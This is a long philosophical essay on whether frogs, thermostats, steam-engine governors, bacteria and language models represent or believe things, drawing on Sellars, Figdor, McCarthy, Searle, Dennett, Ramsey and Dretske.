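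Sellars held that prelinguistic systems, including animals without words, refer to things and characterise them without having a separate symbol for each job. Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, give his example of a map on which one circle stands for the city of Urbana. The circle's size gives the population, and its position gives the distance and direction from Chicago. Sellars also invented a language called Jumblese, which has names but no predicates. To say that an object is blue, a writer of Jumblese writes its name in bold.

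One can read the firing of a fibre in the frog's optic nerve like the circle on the map, as corresponding both to a place and to what is there. Each convexity detector covers one patch of the visual field, so which fibre fires corresponds to the place, and its being a convexity detector corresponds to something small and dark being there.

Sellars distinguished "Humean" from "Aristotelian" representational systems. O'Shea describes the Humean kind as roughly instinctive and associative. A dog that has often heard thunder after lightning may hide under the bed when it sees a flash. This resembles an inference, but the dog needs no general statement about lightning. An Aristotelian system has equivalents of "not", "all" and "some", which let a person think that thunder always follows lightning, deny it, or wonder about exceptions. People have both kinds. Koons and Sachs add that only the environment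 corrects an animal's representations, whereas people also correct one another by talking.

O'Shea quotes Sellars's requirement that even a Humean system be a "perceiving–inferring–remembering–wanting–acting organism", in which all these features depend on one another. The frog perceives and acts, and it is less likely to hunt when it is full, but it doesn't remember a fly once the fly is out of view. The frog therefore meets this standard only marginally, and the bee meets it much better.

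### What the words mean after the move

Even if the analogy holds, philosophers disagree about what a word like "decides" means when a biologist applies it to an animal or something simpler. Figdor defends literalism, the view that psychological verbs in the science of non-humans refer to the same capacities as they do in people, and she began with what scientists write in their journals. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor (2014) compares a report that four-month-old babies prefer watching displays that resemble human walking with a report that a neuron "prefers" inputs of certain frequencies. Most readers take the first report literally and look for another reading of the second. In *Pieces of Mind*, a review of Figdor's book, Smortchkova gives an example that is even harder to take literally, a published claim that the root cap of a plant shows consciousness or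 awareness.

Figdor replies that most psychological verbs work like "rotate", not "pirouette". "Pirouette" is partly about ballet dancers, so the earth can pirouette only in a metaphor. "Rotate" isn't about any particular kind of thing, and both dancers and planets literally do it. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she compares psychological verbs with "vision". People first understood vision from their own case, but a mantis shrimp really does see, though its eyes are very different from ours. She doesn't insist that the new descriptions are true. If it turns out that no neuron prefers anything, the report about the neuron is false, but it must still mean something to be false.

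Her most interesting evidence is a second-order analogy in mathematical form. Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model describes how people make quick two-way decisions, such as whether a stimulus matches a sample. In the model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. The model captures the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and it also fits fruit flies. *Why I am not a Literalist* (Drayson, 2020) describes an experiment by DasGupta and colleagues in which flies had to choose between two concentrations of an odour. As the model predicts, evidence built up more slowly and the flies were less accurate when the concentrations were closer together. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer to reach similar accuracy.

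Figdor then adapts the argument about other people's minds. Decision-making processes cause people's choices, and one model fits the choices of both people and flies. Either the model describes decisions in both, or people are unique and we must interpret the model differently for flies. She prefers the first reading because it is simpler, and concludes that flies probably make decisions too.

A review of Figdor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes to Max Bennett and Peter Hacker the view that psychological words make no sense when applied to anything but humans. Such uses might instead be metaphors. Figdor objects, in a comment on her post *1. The Problem*, that calling them metaphors assumes the word's meaning rules out a literal use, which is the point in dispute. She thinks Sellars held the metaphor view, but his 1981 remarks about bees are hard to read that way.

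Figdor's main opponents say that scientists use words like "decides" as technical terms with a different reference. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she separates two versions of this view, one on which "the fly decides" refers only to a pattern of behaviour and one on which it refers to a weaker relative of human deciding. She finds no principle for separating humans from flies in this way that doesn't assume what it is meant to show. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that two capacities can be similar but distinct without either being a lesser version of the other. For example, researchers discovered echolocation in bats and later found some reason to think that people have it too, though not in the way that bats do.

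Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, argues that most uses of psychological words for plants and bacteria extend senses the words already had, possibly behaviourist ones. Gardeners said that ferns like shade long before anyone modelled a plant's choices, and nobody thought they meant that ferns have feelings. If a biologist's use of "prefers" extends the gardener's use of "likes", the biologist may be speaking literally but hasn't discovered that plants share a capacity with people.

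The dispute matters less for the frog than for the fly or the neuron, because people ordinarily use psychological words for many animals. *Cognition beyond the human domain* (García Rodríguez, 2020) reserves the phrase "unexpected domain" for things such as insects, plants and single cells. The dispute also matters less for "represents" than for "believes", because one definition of representation covers both people and frogs, while the everyday word "believes" carries many more expectations.

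### Which inferences carry over

Queloz, in *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, looks at those expectations one by one. He thinks that when people say a language model "understands" something, they are using a metaphor that adapts the concept to a new kind of case, rather than speaking literally or loosely.

Queloz pictures a concept as a bow tie, with the conditions for applying it on one side and the conclusions people draw from it on the other. People apply the concept of understanding to someone who grasps a subject's connections, handles new cases and can reduce many facts to a few principles. They then conclude, for example, that this person is conscious, can be taken at their word and can be held responsible. A metaphor transfers only some of a concept's links. A listener who hears that "the motor complained" infers that something is wrong with the motor, but doesn't wonder whether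 it has a grievance.

The same test works for the frog, since experiments show which inferences carry over from human seeing and which fail. If a frog sees a fly on its left, we can reasonably infer that its tongue will go left. But anyone who says that frogs see flies might also expect a hungry frog to eat the dead flies lying in front of it, and it won't.

According to Queloz, people who insist that AI systems literally understand have noticed that some inferences carry over from humans to AI, but no longer notice that the word is being stretched. Their opponents, in his view, reject the word altogether because they have noticed that other inferences don't carry over. Figdor (2020), in *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, reports that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel criticises a related assumption, that a thing either has a mind or has nothing mental at all.

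Some researchers would rather not use words like "know" and "believe" for these systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends terms for specific, proven capacities, and suggests saying that a system's output contains an answer instead of saying that the system knows it. It cites Drew McDermott's warning about "wishful mnemonics", as when a programmer names a piece of code UNDERSTAND and starts to think that it understands. The warning is sensible, but Queloz has a good reply to the proposal. Some pattern-matching follows the underlying structure of a subject and some doesn't, and users need to know which kind they are relying on. A writer who calls both kinds "pattern-matching" will soon need other words to distinguish them.

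Queloz's example is a network that learns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network is trained on thousands of solved examples without being given a method. At first it relies on memorised answers, but later it forms a compact circuit that wraps the numbers around a circle and encodes the general principle. One can then infer that it will handle sums it wasn't trained on, as one could of a person who understands clock arithmetic. Queloz calls this understanding without consciousness, and the circuit gives no reason to infer responsibility either.

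A literalist could accept this and say that the inferences that failed were never essential to understanding. It is not obvious who would be right. Queloz allows that metaphors can become ordinary categories, and Sellars thought that whether two words have the same role depends partly on one's purpose. Akagi quotes an example from Sellars in which German "oder" always means "one or the other or both" and English "or" always excludes "both". A translator might still count them as the same word for some purposes. Likewise, "understands" may be close enough for someone deciding whether to trust a sum, but far too strong for a court deciding whom to blame.

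### Matching that comes too cheaply

Any two sets of ten objects can be paired off in 3,628,800 ways. Koons and Sachs use a case like this to show that if nothing causal connects the two sets, no pairing is the right one. Finding *some* correspondence between a brain and its surroundings therefore means very little.

Sellars answered by looking at how the system uses the correspondence. He imagined a robot that moves about, detects objects and prints patterns on an internal tape. The patterns picture the robot's surroundings only because of how the robot's other parts add to the tape, scan it and respond to it. Koons and Sachs note that by 1968 he regarded picturing as a second-order relation between two sets of relations.

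Reider objects that we always infer such correspondences from practical success, and that competing models can be equally successful. This is a serious problem for Sellars's hope that science will eventually describe things as they are in themselves. It is much less serious for frogs, because an experimenter can move an object, record from the frog's nerve and compare the recording with the movement.

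Drayson raises a version of the worry against Figdor. Equations for the flow of liquids also predict the movement of cars, because density and flow rate are related in the same way in both, yet traffic isn't a liquid. Similarly, a model that fits both people and flies doesn't show that flies make decisions. The model didn't show that people make decisions either, since psychologists assumed that when they built it. Other models of how people decide, such as those in which a person recalls the options and applies a rule to them, do not seem to fit flies at all, and Drayson counts this as evidence against the claim that flies make decisions.

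The traffic example is a weaker objection than it seems, because traffic does *flow*. The equations describe something that liquids and cars share, and "flow" is a reasonable name for it. But traffic isn't a liquid, and the equations can't show whether "decide" is more like "flow" or more like "liquid".

As it stands, the five-step argument sets conditions so weak that a mousetrap meets them. A mouse steps on the plate and moves a catch, which releases the bar. The position of the catch is related to the mouse and the bar roughly as the frog's state is to the fly and the tongue. The trap can also go wrong by closing on a finger. If this is enough for representation, both the frog and the mousetrap have representations.

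At least three further relations would set the frog apart.

- The frog has a range of states where the trap has one catch. When the fly is further to the left, different fibres fire and the tongue goes further to the left, so differences among the states match differences among places, and the frog's aim depends on the match.
- An experimenter who changes the state changes the act accordingly, as Ewert's group did in toads.
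- Something other than an observer's preference makes one outcome a success and another a failure. For the frog, selection does this. The trap has only its designer's purpose, and whether a purpose borrowed from people is good enough is a real question about machines.

One could keep adding relations until only people qualified. Drayson uses the philosopher Ned Block's names for the two dangers: chauvinism, which is denying mental states to things that have them, and liberalism, which is attributing them to things that don't. Requiring a believer to put its beliefs into words would be chauvinist, since it excludes babies, while attributing mental states to the mousetrap looks liberal.

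### Reaching a trained machine

The five steps don't mention biology. Sellars's example was a robot, and Figdor calls the present restriction to living things empirical and perhaps temporary, though she has applied literalism only to organisms. But when applied to a trained machine, the analogy lacks some of the support it has for animals.

People and frogs inherited eyes and brains from common vertebrate ancestors, so it would not be surprising if some of the same relations held in both. People and artificial networks have no common ancestor. Similar relations could still arise in a machine, since different lineages have evolved the same function separately, but researchers would have to examine the machine to find out whether they had.

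Similar behaviour is also weaker evidence when the system is a language model. The argument about other people works because shared mental states are the best explanation of shared behaviour. A language model learns from human writing, so it would produce human-sounding sentences whether or not any of its internal states were related to the world as human beliefs are. A frog, by contrast, doesn't learn to strike at flies by copying people. For a language model, the evidence for step 3 therefore has to include tests of its internal states for tracking, use and error, as well as what it writes. Training might set the standard for what counts as an error, as natural selection does for the frog.

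Language models also raise the question of what belongs in the table's "object" row. A fly reflects light into the frog's eye, but a model that learned only from text was trained on sentences about Paris, without any contact with the city. *LLMorphism* contrasts such systems with people, who speak from a particular place in the world, perceive and act in it, and are responsible for what they say. If a state in the model varies only with the *word* "Paris", the analogy supports no more than a representation of words. But most people who believe that Paris is the capital of France also learned it from other people's sentences, so reliance on text can't be enough to rule out a representation of the city.

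## The thermostat and the steam-engine governor

A household thermostat is far simpler than a language model, and its workings are well understood. Older ones contain a strip of two metals. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends, and at a certain temperature it breaks the circuit that runs the furnace. People who agree about how the thermostat works can still disagree about whether it believes that the room is too cold, so their disagreement has to be about what belief is.

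### Three beliefs and a goal

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that a thermostat has three beliefs. The thermostat in his *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it the belief that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, depending on which of these three states it is in, and the goal that the room be all right. In his account, it has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything.

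McCarthy calls it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He calls it *useful* when the ascription helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

He also explains how to choose which beliefs to ascribe. Let B(s, p) mean that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. Nothing so far prevents someone from pairing a bent strip with the sentence "Napoleon won at Waterloo", so McCarthy lists standards for judging a whole set of pairings. Among them are these:

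- The beliefs should include the more obvious consequences of other beliefs, and be as consistent as possible.
- They should change in reasonable ways, for example through observation.
- The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- There should be no more beliefs than it takes to account for the behaviour, which is why stones get none.

A machine believes p if every reasonably good set of pairings includes p. McCarthy compares this to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short.

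A thermostat is so simple that more than one set of beliefs can fit its states. McCarthy offers a second way of pairing states with beliefs, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He says it isn't clear which way is better.

He concedes that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. But he sees a modest benefit in saying that a thermostat "believes the room is too cold", because the description applies to all thermostats, however they measure temperature. The vocabulary also helped when the upstairs of his house got too hot. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was the case, because the fault was a stuck valve.

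Ascribing beliefs is more useful for the time-sharing systems of the 1970s, which divided one computer among many users. If the system won't run a user's program, perhaps it believes that he has used up his quota or has just had a turn. A technician can test these explanations without knowing much about the code.

These examples show that ascribing beliefs is useful, but it is harder to establish that it is legitimate. If you hear that your aunt believes the room is too cold, you might expect her to shut the window, fetch a cardigan or complain, whereas all you can expect of a thermostat with that belief is that it will turn on the furnace. By McCarthy's standard, the sentence seems to express much less about the thermostat than about your aunt.

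### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought the idea absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers and recalls that when he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy listed the three.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, accepts that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature and an automatic door knows when to open. He takes these remarks to be metaphors, the view that Figdor's literalism opposes in the case of animals. We make tools for our own purposes, so we naturally describe them as if they had purposes too. Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees, since his French is worse than his English and his German is worse still, but he thinks a machine such as an adding machine understands nothing at all, rather than very little.

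Searle's main argument in the paper is about computer programs. He imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and sends out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. He concludes that running the right program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

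He also thinks that the study of the mind starts from facts, such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, recommends comparing cases before settling on definitions. Early chemists could not have safely defined gold by its colour and hardness before comparing many samples, because gold might have come in several forms, as carbon does. Allen suggests treating philosophers' accounts of what makes a state about something as first attempts at classification, which we might revise after comparing people, animals and machines.

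In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replies that Searle misunderstood him. McCarthy denies that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. He argues that only some systems are best described as having beliefs, and that thermostats sometimes are. For example, you could tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. He also compares the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with empty sets and single objects, but the system works better with 0 and 1 included.

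The child does learn something true about the thermostat, and learns it quickly. But Searle could agree, since a metaphor can be useful too.

Searle's better point is that the strip has something to do with keeping a *room* comfortable only because people put it on a wall for that reason. According to Allen, the philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed that what a computer's states are about derives from something outside the computer, but by 1987 he was arguing that this is true of people too. On his view, the human body is a survival machine for its genes, and we can't say what our mental states are about without knowing what they evolved for. If Dennett is right, the thermostat can't be ruled out as a believer just because its purpose comes from people, though it may still lack other things that believers need.

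### Dennett's three stances

Dennett approached belief through prediction. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his three strategies for predicting what something will do. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17.

- **The physical stance** uses the laws of physics and the object's physical make-up. An engineer could calculate how far each metal contracts at 17 degrees and whether the strip closes the circuit.
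- **The design stance** ignores the materials and assumes that the object will work as designed. The instructions say that the furnace comes on below 19 degrees, so it will come on.
- **The intentional stance** treats the object as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The thermostat wants the room to be at 20 and believes that it is colder, so it will call for heat.

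Here the intentional stance gives the same prediction as the instructions. People don't come with instructions, and their physics is too complicated to use, so the intentional stance is usually the only practical choice. One of its rules of thumb is that people believe the truths that matter to them and that they have had a chance to learn. If people in a pub are discussing AI while a football match is on television, those who care only about football will probably leave knowing the score and little about AI.

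Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. In *True Believers*, the essay that jbkjr summarises, he has a Martian compete with an ordinary person who overhears one side of a phone call. The person hears a woman ask her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to pick up some wine, and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation, and the person's success looks like magic to him. Dennett argues that the person has noticed a real pattern, which the Martian would miss if he thought only in terms of particles.

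The same essay explains when ascribing a belief to a thermostat means something substantial. Someone could take the simple control mechanism off the wall and connect it to a float to regulate the water in a tank, or connect it differently to control the speed of a train. The mechanism itself would not change, so nothing in it determines that its "beliefs" are about temperature rather than water or speed.

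Dennett then gives the thermostat a way to see whether the people in the room are shivering, lets them tell it how cold they are, and adds enough geography for it to conclude that the weather is probably cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. This device is much harder to connect to a water tank without rebuilding it, because so much of what goes on inside it makes sense only if it is dealing with a cold house. As its links to the world multiply, fewer interpretations fit, and saying that it believes the house is cold becomes a substantive claim. McCarthy's cryptogram is similar, since a longer message has fewer possible solutions.

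Dennett didn't think real belief begins at any particular point in this process. The simple thermostat is at one end of a series that continues through robots to people.

### A table of every conversation

Interpretationism is the view that something has beliefs and desires if and only if its behavior can be predicted well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. It implies that Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, has beliefs regardless of what is inside his head. Dennett called himself an interpretationist in one respect and a realist in another. He thought that beliefs are objective, but that we can discover them only by trying the intentional stance and seeing how well it works.

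In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to refute any such view. Its programmers fill a table with every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could discuss its childhood or change its mind about a film. We could predict its remarks very well by taking the intentional stance, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster.

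Interpretationists, including Dennett, reply that nobody could build such a lookup table. If there are 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there are 10⁹⁰ possible thirty-turn conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So a lookup table can't explain how a real system handles long, unfamiliar conversations. The system must produce its replies by some internal process that needs less storage.

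That makes good behaviour much better evidence about what goes on inside, but interpretationism still has a problem as a definition of belief. If belief is defined as being well predicted, the table would have beliefs if it existed, and most people think it wouldn't. An interpretationist can accept this consequence or add a requirement about how the system produces its behaviour, but with that requirement the view is no longer only about prediction.

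A simple thermostat could literally be a lookup table with three lines: too cold, heat on; too hot, heat off; otherwise, no change. Nobody would think a more sophisticated process lay behind it.

In a comment on jbkjr's post, Chris Leong describes a metal ball that someone moves with a hidden magnet. The ball might seem to chase some things and avoid others, but it has no goals itself. In another comment, Rohin Shah asks why a system that has behaved like a rational agent so far should keep doing so in very different circumstances. Researchers who predict a language model's choices from the beliefs it states face the same question. jbkjr replies that one can require the predictions to hold in new situations, but agrees that expecting them to hold takes further assumptions about how the system works inside.

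### Watt's governor

One of Dennett's alternative uses for the thermostat was controlling speed, a problem engineers had solved long before thermostats were common. In the late eighteenth century, James Watt adapted the centrifugal governor, a device already used in windmills, to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant rate even as the steam pressure and the load changed.

1. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle at a speed proportional to its own.
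2. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise.
3. The rising arms pull on a linkage that partly closes the steam valve.
4. The engine gets less steam and slows down. The arms fall, the valve opens again, and the speed settles.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among cognitive scientists with his 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* He contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve and moves it. The computational governor would contain representations, such as a number standing for the speed. Watt's does the same job without measuring or calculating anything, and van Gelder suggested that the mind might be more like Watt's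 device.

He gave this equation for the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle of the arms, measured from hanging straight down, and t is time. The left-hand side is the arms' angular acceleration. The speed of the engine is ω and n is a gearing constant, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The first term on the right describes the outward swing caused by the spinning. The second describes gravity pulling the arms down, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the arms. The third describes friction in the hinges, where r is a constant and dθ/dt is how fast the angle is changing.

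When the engine runs steadily, the arms stay at a constant angle and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). A spindle with arms 25 centimetres long holds them at about 56 degrees when it turns 80 times a minute and at about 64 degrees when it turns 90 times. Below roughly 60 turns a minute, the arms hang straight down.

If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 80 turns a minute to 90, the arms are still at 56 degrees for an instant, because the speed determines how the arms accelerate and their angle takes time to change. As the arms rise, they move the valve, which changes the speed.

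### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so helps a system behave appropriately. He gave four reasons to deny that the governor's arm angle represents the engine's speed in this way, though he admitted that the idea is tempting. Engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations, which suggests that the concept of representation explains nothing here. Correlation between the angle and the speed would not be enough for representation, and the two aren't properly correlated anyway, because the angle lags behind whenever the speed is changing. Most importantly, he thought that "represents" is too simple a word for the relationship, since the angle and the speed continuously determine each other.

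William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle does represent the speed. He thinks that representation involves a thing represented, a representation and a user. In the governor, these are the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the arms and the steam valve. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to encode the speed in a form that the valve mechanism could use. Engineers may not use the word "representation", but anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would start with how the arms register the speed.

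Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't enough, which is why he requires a user. He doesn't think the lag matters, because anything that takes time to produce can be out of date, and a representation has to be capable of being wrong. Following Millikan, he argues that the alarms of an instrument built to detect radiation leaks would represent leaks even if there had never been a leak and every alarm was false. He also sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something that it helps to change.

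That last reply seems right. A driver's view of the road affects the steering, which changes the view, and nobody concludes that the driver doesn't see the road. But the reply about the lag awkwardly implies that if the angle represents the current speed, it is wrong whenever the speed is changing, which is when the governor has to correct it.

The lag also shows that the arms' motion contains more information about the engine's speed than the governor uses. Someone who recorded the angle of the arms, its rate of change and its acceleration could use van Gelder's equation to calculate the exact speed at any moment while the arms were raised. But the valve's position depends only on the angle.

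Bechtel calls the governor only a very low-level representation, like those in the frog's retina, and accepts that van Gelder may have had something more sophisticated in mind.

### A job for a representation to do

Van Gelder and Bechtel agree about how the governor works, so their dispute is hard to settle by looking at it more closely. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey suggested another approach, which he calls the job description challenge. He asks anyone who calls a state a representation to explain what the state does *as* a representation, beyond being one cause in a series.

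Ramsey's example of something that doesn't qualify as a representation is the firing pin of a gun. Pulling the trigger moves the pin, and the pin sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement depends reliably on the trigger, and the gunsmith put it there for that reason. Yet nobody says that this causal relay represents the trigger.

He contrasts two driverless cars on a track with an S-bend. One has rods that touch the walls and turn the wheels away from them. The other has a groove shaped like the track, and as the car moves forward, a pin slides along the groove and turns the wheels. The rods are relays, like the firing pin. The groove works like a map, because the car gets round the bends only if the groove matches the shape of the track. If someone put in a groove shaped like a different track, the car would crash, and the mismatch would explain why.

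The thermostat's strip seems to fail Ramsey's test, because warmth bends it and the bend breaks a circuit. Dretske would reply that the designer connected the strip to the furnace *because* it indicates the temperature, so indicating is its job. But the gunsmith could say something similar about the firing pin. Bechtel's description of the valve as a "user" of the governor's arms has the same weakness, since the cartridge "uses" the pin in much the same way.

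The governor's arms are a slightly better candidate for a representation than the firing pin, which has either moved or not. The arms can take a range of angles that correspond, at steady speeds, to a range of engine speeds, and the governor works because the order of the angles matches the order of the speeds. This is a very simple version of what the groove does. In *Representations Gone Mental* (2014), the philosopher Alex Morgan argues that there is no real distinction between Ramsey's relays and his maplike representations once both are properly spelled out. He concludes that maplike representations exist even in plants and so are not distinctive of minds.

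Ramsey also classes the frog's bug detectors as relays, so anyone who uses his test to exclude the thermostat has to accept that the frog doesn't represent the fly either. But the groove has an advantage over all of these, because it contains the shape of bends that the car hasn't reached yet.

### How the two machines do on the five questions

| | Thermostat strip | Governor arms |
|---|---|---|
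| Does the state track the thing? | Yes, as long as the strip is as warm as the room | Yes, at steady speeds high enough to lift the arms |
| Does the machine use the state because it tracks the thing? | Yes. If the strip jams, the furnace stops responding to the room | Yes. If the hinges jam, the valve stops responding to the engine |
| Can the state be wrong? | Yes, judged by the designer's purpose | Yes, judged by the designer's purpose |
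| Can the state work while the thing is absent? | No | No |
| Does it combine freely with other states? | No | No |

The third answer is the most disputed. When a child holds a candle under the thermostat, the strip bends exactly as it should at that temperature. It misrepresents something only if its content is that the *room* is too hot, since the strip itself really is. The frog's pellet raises the same problem, but we can ask the thermostat's designer, who was trying to keep a room comfortable. Someone who accepts borrowed purposes will say that the thermostat made a mistake, while Searle would say that only the people relying on it could be mistaken.

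The candle also shows that the thermostat has no perceptual constancy. A person who felt the heat of a candle on one hand would still know that the room was cold, but the thermostat can't separate the room's temperature from the strip's. The philosopher Tyler Burge treats such constancy as the mark of genuine perceptual representation, and by that standard the thermostat doesn't perceive the room's temperature. It also fails the test of decoupling, though a more modern thermostat might do better. If the modern one has learned how long the house takes to warm up, and starts the furnace at half past five so that the bedrooms are warm by seven, it is using a stored fact about the house that no sensor is registering at the time.

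Dretske and Bechtel treat the first three answers as enough for representation. Van Gelder denied that the governor represents anything, and Ramsey's test counts against both machines. Anyone who requires decoupling will also deny that either machine represents.

Fewer people would accept these answers as enough for belief. McCarthy does, and Dennett does in the thin sense that puts the thermostat at the bottom of a series. Chalmers grants it a representation and a goal but perhaps no beliefs. The generality constraint rules out belief. Under this constraint, a thermostat that could believe the room is too cold and the water is hot would also have to be able to believe the water is too cold, but the simple thermostat has no separate states for "room" and "cold" to recombine. McCarthy saw this and wasn't troubled by it. He wrote that we needn't say the thermostat understands the concept of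 "too cold", because the structure of the sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

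## Bacteria and paramecia

Bacteria have no nerve cells, while a frog's brain has millions. Yet many bacteria swim reliably towards places that suit them, and biologists understand some of the mechanisms almost molecule by molecule. Anyone who says that a frog represents its surroundings and a thermostat doesn't should be able to explain whether a bacterium is more like the frog or the thermostat, and why.

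### A compass made of crystals

In the 1970s, the microbiologist Richard Blakemore was looking through a microscope at mud from around Woods Hole, Massachusetts, when he noticed that some of the bacteria kept swimming north. According to Friend's *Frontiers of Science* (1980), an article in a children's magazine, he found that he could steer them with a small bar magnet. These magnetotactic bacteria need water with little or no oxygen, and this is how they reach it:

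1. The cell takes in iron and builds crystals of magnetite, each about 50 nanometres across. A crystal of that size is a single tiny magnet.
2. The crystals form a chain, so their magnetism adds up and the whole cell works like a compass needle.
3. The earth's magnetic field turns the cell until it lies along a field line. The cell doesn't have to do anything for this to happen, and a dead one turns in the same way.
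4. The cell's flagella, which are rotating filaments, push it in whatever direction it is facing.
5. In the northern hemisphere, field lines slope down into the ground towards the north. A cell that swims north therefore also swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface.

A chain of twenty crystals is strong enough to keep the cell roughly aligned with the earth's field. Turning the cell sideways to the field would take about fifteen times the energy of a typical knock from a water molecule. The cell therefore wobbles, but it still moves along the field line at over 90% of the speed it would have if it swam perfectly straight.

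Bacteria grown without enough iron form no crystals and don't respond to magnets. The direction of the crystal chain therefore tracks the direction of the field, and this is why the chain steers the cell.

### E. coli and the last few seconds

*E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims towards sugars and amino acids. It compares concentrations over time as it swims, because it is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long and the concentration differs little between its two ends. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 with a close relative, *Salmonella*. They suddenly mixed the cells into a stronger, uniform solution of an attractive chemical. For a while, the cells swam smoothly, as they would if heading towards a source.

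*E. coli* can't steer. It swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a random direction. It gets closer to food by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. The mechanism that controls tumbling has a fast part and a slow part.

1. Molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, bind to receptors on the cell's surface.
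2. This quickly reduces the activity of CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors on the inside. CheA activates a small protein that makes the flagella reverse, which causes tumbling. More aspartate therefore means fewer tumbles.
3. Meanwhile, another enzyme adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity again. CheA activates an enzyme that removes them. So methyl groups build up when CheA is less active than usual and come off when it is more active.
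4. Methylation takes several seconds to catch up. Until it does, the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while the binding reflects the concentration now. If there is more aspartate now, CheA is unusually quiet and the cell keeps going.

A simplified model puts the slow part into one equation:

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

Here m is the amount of methylation, t is time, a is CheA's activity, a₀ is its usual activity, and k is a constant that sets how fast methylation changes. Methylation stops changing only when a = a₀, at any concentration, so cells that have adapted tumble equally often in weak and strong broth. CheA's activity tracks changes in concentration, while the amount of methylation depends on the level the cell has adapted to.

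Mutants show that the cell uses both. Those that can't add methyl groups hardly ever tumble, while those that can't remove them tumble almost constantly, and both kinds are bad at finding food.

The methyl groups only set the level against which the cell's present surroundings count as better or worse. They also look like a case of decoupling, since they correspond to the concentration at a place the cell left dozens of body lengths ago, but they can't guide the cell back there, and they fade within seconds or minutes. These states don't combine freely with others either. Signals about several chemicals converge on CheA, but together they can affect only when the cell tumbles.

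### What does the magnet make the bacterium get wrong?

The philosopher Fred Dretske made magnetotactic bacteria famous in a 1986 paper called "Misrepresentation". He imagined someone holding a bar magnet near a northern bacterium so that it swims up into water rich in oxygen, which may kill it. Moving the bacterium to the southern hemisphere would have the same result, because field lines there slope up towards the north. (Southern bacteria have the opposite polarity and swim south.)

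Whether the bacterium has misrepresented anything depends on what its chain of crystals represents, if it represents anything.

| Possible content | Bar magnet in the north | Northern bacterium moved south |
|---|---|---|
| Water low in oxygen is this way | Wrong | Wrong |
| The earth's magnetic north is this way | Wrong | Right |
| The magnetic field here points this way | Right | Right |

The bacterium needs to avoid oxygen, which is a reason to think the chain represents the direction of safe water. Millikan defends this view for the same reason that she thinks the frog represents food. The swimming system gets the cell somewhere safe only if safe water is where the chain points. But Dretske pointed out that we could also say the chain's function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which it does accurately even beside the bar magnet. On that description, the bacterium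 makes no mistake when the magnet leads it into oxygen.

Dretske wanted a reason to prefer one description, and thought a more complicated animal might provide it. Suppose an animal can detect a predator by sight or by smell, and both lead to the same inner state. That state can't be about just the look or just the smell, but it could still be about *this look or that smell*, so Dretske added learning. If the animal can keep learning new signs of the predator, the state can't be about any fixed list of signs, which leaves only the predator.

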